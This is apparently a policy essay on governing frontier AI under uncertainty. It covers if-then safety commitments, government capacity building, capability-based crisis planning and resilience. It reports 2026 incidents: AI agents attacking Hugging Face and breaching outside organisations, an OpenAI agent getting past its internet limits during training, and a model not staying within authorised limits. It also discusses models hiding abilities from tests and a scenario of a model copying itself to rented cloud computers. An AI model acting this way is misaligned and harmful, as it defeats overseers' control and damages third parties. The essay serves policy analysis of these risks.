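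The example shows that prediction can count as evidence, but AI is harder to predict. Physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, whereas Bommasani and colleagues describe the science of testing AI as immature. A prediction about what a model will do therefore deserves less confidence. Their historical cases are more useful because they concern companies that knew more than the public. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and energy companies documented climate risks internally. Bommasani and colleagues don't accuse AI companies of doing the same, but they conclude that outsiders need ways to check what companies claim.

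They also recommend that policymakers look at marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. This protects developers from blame for risks that already existed. But measuring marginal risk well takes time, as the biology trial by Hong and colleagues showed.

Most of the report's proposals would produce evidence without limiting what companies may build. They include protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside evaluators and a system for reporting incidents. SB 53, which California adopted later in 2025, includes some duties of this kind. The proposals are a good compromise while the main risk is ignorance, but they would not stop a company from releasing a model that the evidence showed to be dangerous.

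### The warnings of 2026

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, three days after it ended. By 20 July, OpenAI had found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. So the harm was visible almost at once, and investigators could trace it.

Companies responded first. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused training aimed at its next releases for two weeks, and its *Path to Astra* says it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

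On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. No law required OpenAI to take either step, and the company could decide when to resume.

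Members of Congress were quick to propose a law but had more difficulty passing one. On 23 July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that a new bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that on 15 September Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on an AI bill of their own. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, called the window to legislate before the November elections "essentially shut".

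The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. In June, before the attack, President Trump had ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a one-page accord, and the vice president praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump called the accord "self-policing". It includes controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

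CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the administration and the companies set dates on 3 December for the companies to hire an outside auditor (by 31 December 2026) and have minimum internal standards (by 31 January 2027). If the companies meet the January deadline, the standards will be in place more than six months after the attack. At the 4.7-month doubling time AISI estimated in February, frontier models could by then complete hacking tasks about 2.6 times as long as those they could complete in July.

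The elections on 3 November may change this. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for compulsory safety rules for frontier developers, but describes the scope and timing as uncertain because Republicans still hold the White House. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, but these measures don't control how agents behave. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), legislation will probably be hard to pass, partly because Trump objects to anything that might hinder the industry.

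An optimist can fairly say that the warnings worked. The harm was visible and traceable, and it came early enough for companies to change course. OpenAI gave up training time and a product launch without a court order. Two companies publicly disclosed embarrassing failures, and voters then elected a Congress that is more eager to act.

A pessimist can point out that Anthropic's models had been breaching outside organisations since April, but the company disclosed this only on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. OpenAI had strengthened its controls by September, but another agent still got past them. The government's main response was an agreement that it can't enforce.

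The optimist is right that people noticed the harm, but the September incident shows that people can notice a harm without correcting it. It is too early to say that Congress has failed, since few legislatures could pass a careful statute in five months. The time legislation takes is a reason to prepare rules in advance. The clearest binding duties on American frontier developers come from states that acted before the summer. California's SB 53 was already law, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was final by April, according to Mondaq.

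A government can also learn little about other dangers from one year's experience. These agents attacked computer systems that their owners could investigate and repair. An engineered epidemic might begin with mass deaths, so a government can't count on a mild case coming first.

Comparing early action with waiting has to account for slow responses as well as missed warnings. Suppose there is a 95% chance of a warning, which on its own was enough to favour waiting, but the government acts in time on only 80% of warnings. The chance of a timely response is then 76%. With the same costs as before, W rises from 0.6 to about 2.5, so a measure is worth adopting early if it has more than a 40% chance of success.

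## Rules designed to depend less on prediction

An early measure is worthwhile only if it has a decent chance of working, and a rule tied to a forecast date or to today's training methods often doesn't. Researchers have proposed several designs that need less foresight. A rule can take effect when an ability appears instead of on a set date. A government can build its capacity to regulate before it decides what to regulate. It can also work out what it would have to do in many different crises, or make society harder to damage. None of these requires knowing when AI will reach a given level, but most still rely on somebody noticing the problem and acting on it, and the 2026 evidence on whether that happens is mixed.

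### If a model can do this, then do that

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky's paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes commitments to put specified safeguards in place if an AI model has a specified ability. Several AI companies have adopted versions of this idea in their safety frameworks.

For example, a company's trigger might be a model's ability to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The company could test for this with a set of questions about laboratory work, followed by a trial with novices if the model does well. The safeguards might be filters that block such requests and better protection of the model's weights against theft. The company also has to say what it will do if the model has the ability and the safeguards aren't ready, such as delay the release or stop training.

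The company can write this commitment without knowing whether the ability will appear in 2027 or 2035. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests as tripwires rather than forecasts. But the commitment works only if the test detects the ability in time, the company is able to prepare the safeguards, and the company keeps its promise. If each has an 80% chance and the three are independent, the commitment works only about half the time.

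### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's safety framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels, and the highest is Critical. In the framework's first version, from December 2023, the Critical level for cybersecurity included finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in any software project.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a launch as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, for the first time. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber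 tools* (2026).

This is a fairly good result for if-then commitments. OpenAI acted before it had proof, and its controls applied inside the company as well as to customers. But OpenAI also chose the threshold, ran the tests and decided its safeguards were good enough. Under the 2023 version, it could release a model only if the rating *after* safeguards was medium or lower. A rule like that allows a developer to release even a Critical model if it believes its safeguards lower the risk by two levels. Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one.

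The case also shows that a threshold can leave little time to act. OpenAI went from its first High launch to its first Critical model in about seven months. If a legislature had started work in February 2026 on a statute that took 18 months to pass, it would have finished about 11 months after Astra's release.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A commitment can also fail because the company changes it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to say that the company would pause development if a model needed safeguards that it couldn't put in place. The original version also committed Anthropic to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reports that Anthropic had removed the financial commitment by March 2025.

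Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, also dropped the unconditional pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mengesha and colleagues say any slowdown now depends on rivals taking measures that others can verify.

The argument for this change is reasonable, but it applied just as well when Anthropic made the promise. If one of three equally advanced companies pauses for six months while the other two carry on, the public faces nearly the same danger, and the company that paused loses customers and perhaps its influence over how the industry behaves. Governments therefore probably shouldn't rely on a promise that hurts the company most when it has to keep it. A law that imposed the same condition on every developer would remove much of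 the disadvantage, at least within one country.

Companies still pause voluntarily, but a government can't plan around pauses it doesn't control. OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 followed incidents, and Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* reports that Anthropic is delaying its next model to make it safer and more secure.

### Dangers missing from the list

An if-then commitment covers only the abilities somebody thought to include. This is Collman, Rogero and Brewer's main criticism of five company frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. Their paper appeared in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series whose pieces are presented as their authors' views.

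One paper compares developing frontier AI to crossing a minefield. A company should avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and allow for those it can't detect yet. The paper found that most companies' frameworks attempted the first, some attempted the second, and hardly any dealt with the third. Anthropic, for example, promised to make a compelling case that it had left out no threat posing a substantial risk, but it excluded highly persuasive AI from its commitments because it didn't understand that ability well enough.

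Google DeepMind planned to look for the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause a given harm. Collman and colleagues doubt that such a set always exists. A model might help create a pathogen because it knows a lot of practical biology, because it can learn any skill quickly, or because it is good at planning and delegating. A company that tests only for knowledge of biology could miss a model that is dangerous for either of the other two reasons.

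They also accuse the companies of treating a negative test as proof that an ability is absent. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and their test misses it in 20% of the models that have it. If the test never gives a false alarm and the model passes, there is still about an 8% chance that it has the ability. If models learn to hide the ability and the test misses half of those that have it, the chance rises to about 18%.

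Collman and colleagues want companies to publish their estimate of the total risk, how often their tests and safeguards fail, and how much remaining risk they accept. They note that NASA often publishes its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop.

A defender of the frameworks could reply that a number for dangers nobody has thought of would be little more than a guess, and that precise-looking guesses can mislead, as Stirling found with the costs of energy technologies. Collman and colleagues expect people to dispute the numbers and consider this an advantage, because critics could then see which beliefs a company relies on. A defender could also reply that companies now sometimes act only because they can't rule out an ability, as they did with biological weapons in 2025 and with Astra. This partly allows for tests that miss things, but only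 for abilities already on the list.

The demand for error rates is the stronger part of the criticism, because evaluators can measure them. For example, they could train a model to hide an ability and count how often their tests find it. They can't run such a test for a danger that isn't on the list, so a company's estimate of total risk would be much less reliable.

Collman and colleagues complained that Anthropic had standards for deployment and security but none for training or development. The agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 were still in testing, which supports this complaint.

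### Keeping options open

Companies wrote these thresholds, but to enforce them a government would need a legal right to see the test results and staff who understand the tests. *Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, argues that governments should build this kind of capacity now and avoid strict regulation until they know more.

Winter and Bullock assume there is a real possibility, within ten years, of AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They also assume deep uncertainty about what such AI could do, its risks and benefits, and how best to govern it. They think some government oversight is inevitable because such AI would have military uses. Finally, they assume that building the necessary institutions takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists to start.

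| Capacity | What they propose |
|---|---|
| Information | Companies publish their safety policies, report sensitive details to a federal agency, and later undergo audits |
| Whistleblowing | The law protects employees who report serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law |
| Evaluation | Congress gives the US testing centre, CAISI, a legal basis, more money and a wider role |
| Security | The government sets voluntary standards for protecting model weights and can make them a condition of grants and contracts |
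| Staff | Agencies pay more, hire faster and can call on a reserve of private-sector experts in an emergency |
| Definitions | An agency decides which models count as "frontier" and updates the definition |

Most of this would take companies very little effort. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have sent one email every few months under a reporting rule that the US government proposed and later abandoned.

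Their best argument for flexible definitions is SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after legislators passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying base model, not counting earlier experiments. California would have needed a new law to change the threshold, but an agency could have done it much faster.

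A government that follows this strategy doesn't have to predict which danger will come first or which rule will suit it. Winter and Bullock go further and argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such measures, because even a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify the cost. But expertise is also a constraint. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and an expert who works on one danger isn't available for another. The government still has to set priorities, so it needs some idea of which dangers are more likely or more serious.

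A government that builds new capacity also has to decide when to use it. Winter and Bullock think substantive regulation could become necessary once transformative AI is imminent and serious risks are appearing. Regulating at that point depends on timely warning, as does the case for waiting.

They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them against companies or citizens it dislikes. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government appears to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. Their caution is sensible, but leaving out these powers could mean that officials who fully understand an emergency lack the authority to stop it.

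Bullock (2026) considers the strategy compatible with liability, private regulators and rules that let companies choose their own safety measures. He admits that a libertarian might see it as giving the government a tool and promising that agencies won't use it where it isn't needed.

### Working backwards from a crisis

Mengesha and colleagues offer a method for deciding which capacities to build. It comes from defence and homeland security, where planners ask what a government must be able to do across a wide range of emergencies, without ranking them by likelihood.

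They think ranking works badly for rare and new dangers. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans based on it didn't account for people spreading a disease without having symptoms, as they did with Covid-19. Britain's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away or with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year.

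The first step is to collect varied scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues use four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class, they pick three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and look for scenarios that match each of the eight combinations. This keeps whichever danger is in the news from dominating the list. By contrast, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a US list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism.

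They then list 65 capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as "contain" and "computing power". For each capability in each scenario, raters decide whether it is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.

Mengesha and colleagues mention a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself from its developer's computers to computers rented from a cloud company. They ask who would detect this, which agency would be in charge, whom it would consult and what legal powers it would need. The timeline and ratings below are invented to show how the method would work.

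| Time | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The model copies itself to a domestic cloud company, using a stolen account |
| Day 2 | The cloud company notices the account and tells the government |
| Day 4 | The model is still running only at that company |
| Day 6 | Copies are running in several other countries |

One example is the power to order a cloud company to shut down a customer's computers. Raters look for the first moment when the order is needed, a well-meaning government would know that and want to act, and the order could reach its target. Nobody in government knows at hour 0, and all three conditions are first met on day 2. The order could end the crisis at that point, so raters judge its effectiveness as if the government issued it then.

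Next, they ask whether the government could improvise the order. A shutdown would work as well on day 4 as on day 2, but by day 6 it would be too late. The government therefore has two days to find a legal power, identify the right computers and issue the order. If no such power exists, two days is too short, and the government has to prepare in advance.

| Capability | Could improvise it? | Response fails without it? | Effectiveness | Side effects |
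|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the shutdown | No | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Put one agency in charge | No | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Get other governments to act together | No | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Warn the public | Yes | No | 1 | 2 |

Which capabilities qualify depends on the government's aims. If it wants any capability that is at least partly effective and has side effects scored below 3, the first three qualify. If it requires capabilities that can decide the outcome, only the shutdown order qualifies. If it accepts no side effects beyond money and effort, the shutdown order no longer qualifies, because it might cut off innocent customers. The planners repeat this for every scenario and count how often each capability qualifies.

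Mengesha and colleagues have tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings of each, so they put little weight on the results. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But under the rule that counts only decisive measures, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed AI in 32%.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were essential at the same time. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each of the 12 ready, it would have only a 28% chance of having them all ready. Preparing half of the capabilities may therefore provide much less than half the benefit of preparing all of them.

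The method doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, but it still involves some judgement about likelihood. Every scenario counts equally, so adding three more cyberattack scenarios would raise the priority of whatever stops cyberattacks. The ratings are also informed guesses wherever no state has acted before. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't establish when a government should start paying for a capability.

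### Limiting the damage

The fourth design starts with the people and services that AI could harm. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* introduces *A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, which three researchers developed with support from Mila. The guide recommends reducing vulnerabilities, limiting the spread of harm, and preserving the ability to adapt as knowledge grows.

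A simple calculation shows why limiting the spread requires less prediction. Suppose each organisation that fails causes r others to fail, on average, and each of those causes another r. If r is less than 1, one initial failure leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

failures. At r = 0.8 the total is 5, and at r = 0.5 it is 2. A government that gets r down from 0.8 to 0.5 therefore cuts the total by 60%, whether there is one attack a year or a hundred. It doesn't need to know who will attack or which model they will use.

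Other fields have long used this approach. Shipbuilders divide a hull into watertight compartments without knowing where a rock will strike. Variety offers similar protection in ecology, since a single disease can destroy a field planted with one kind of crop. AI products that share a model also share its defects. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, from RAND (2026), draws on engineering, psychology and ecology to argue that resilience should be the central goal of AI policy. Mengesha and colleagues take a more practical lesson from the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19, in which officials built the response networks they needed only after the crisis had begun.

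Governments still have to predict what is vulnerable, and this changes as people adopt AI. The share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, so a service that could once run without AI may no longer be able to. The defences also have to suit the harm. Separating a hospital's computer networks does nothing to protect patients from a new virus, and Britain's experience with Covid-19 shows that preparing for one version of a threat can leave a country exposed to another. Only prevention would help against a harm that nobody could recover from. As with terrorism, governments also need some idea of how often attacks will happen to judge whether an expensive measure is worth buying.

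### If progress stalls or speeds up

Nobody has tested the four designs against one another, so this comparison is a judgement based on how they work.

| Design | Cost if AI progress stalls | Usefulness if it accelerates | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitments | Low, since companies mostly pay for tests | High, if tests and safeguards keep up | Weeks for a company's policy, often over a year for a law |
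| Keeping options open | Moderate public spending, much of it unnecessary | High, if the government acts in time | Months for simple reporting, years for expert staff |
| Capability-based planning | Low for the plan, higher for capabilities held in reserve | High for a complete set, possibly very low for a partial one | Months for a plan, years for new legal powers |
| Reducing vulnerability | Low overall, where measures also prevent ordinary failures | Moderate, because attacks may outgrow defences | Weeks to years |

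If AI progress stalls, spending on reducing vulnerability is the easiest to defend, because hospitals have network failures anyway. Winter and Bullock accept that their policies would be mostly redundant in that case. Capability-based planning would also lose some of its value, since most of the scenarios Mengesha and colleagues collected don't fit the slowest of the British government's five futures for 2030.

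Faster progress would strain if-then commitments the most. At twice the pace, the seven months between OpenAI's first High launch and its first Critical model would shrink to three and a half. A company might be able to prepare safeguards in that time, but a legislature couldn't write a law. Designs that build capacity in advance would become more valuable, provided governments had started early enough.

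The designs can also make up for one another's gaps. Capability-based planning doesn't specify when a government should pay for a capability, but an if-then threshold can. If the threshold's test misses an AI system's ability, reducing vulnerability still offers some protection. A government could sensibly start by choosing a lead agency for each kind of crisis, a cheap step that Mengesha and colleagues recommend. It could also begin at once on expert staff and legal powers, which take the longest.

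In the United States, even modest measures could take a while to become law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in both parties support whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reporting. But overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. With 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives, supporters would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted for the bill.

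### Rules that are easy to weaken

If officials can update a rule quickly, they can also weaken it quickly. Anthropic's policy shows how this can happen in a company. Anthropic first removed the financial backing for a promise and later removed the promise's unconditional pause. OpenAI's 2023 framework included an exception from the start, which allowed further development of even a Critical model if the work enhanced safety. Collman and colleagues argue that this exception could cover almost any training method.

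Flexible rules also make it harder for companies to plan how to comply. A developer commits money to chips and training runs long before it has a model to sell, and it can't budget for duties that an agency might change at any moment. Winter and Bullock note that early versions of SB 1047 defined the models it covered in a way that was easier to update. Legislators probably added the $100 million threshold, which DeepSeek soon made obsolete, to reassure start-ups. Winter and Bullock also accept that agencies answer less directly to voters than legislatures do, and propose giving agencies narrow powers with close oversight by elected officials.

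Rigid rules don't always make planning easier. The EU's AI Act attaches some duties to models rather than to the companies that make them, so a company that modifies an existing model often can't tell whether it has made a new one with its own full set of duties.

Legislators can answer much of the objection by fixing the procedure for changing a rule's number instead of the number itself. For example, a law could let an agency lower a compute threshold by at most half every six months, with six months' notice. A company starting a training run would know the strictest rule it could face over the next six months. Over three years, the agency could lower the threshold up to 64-fold, which is more than enough to offset the 23-fold efficiency gain at the centre of Ho and colleagues' range, but not the 147-fold gain at the fast end.

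The same law could make rules harder to relax than to tighten, for instance by requiring a legislative vote to relax them. It could also forbid developers to change their own thresholds while testing a model against them. These provisions would have made the companies' commitments harder to weaken, but they would also keep mistaken restrictions in force longer, so they suit duties to test and report better than limits on what companies may build.
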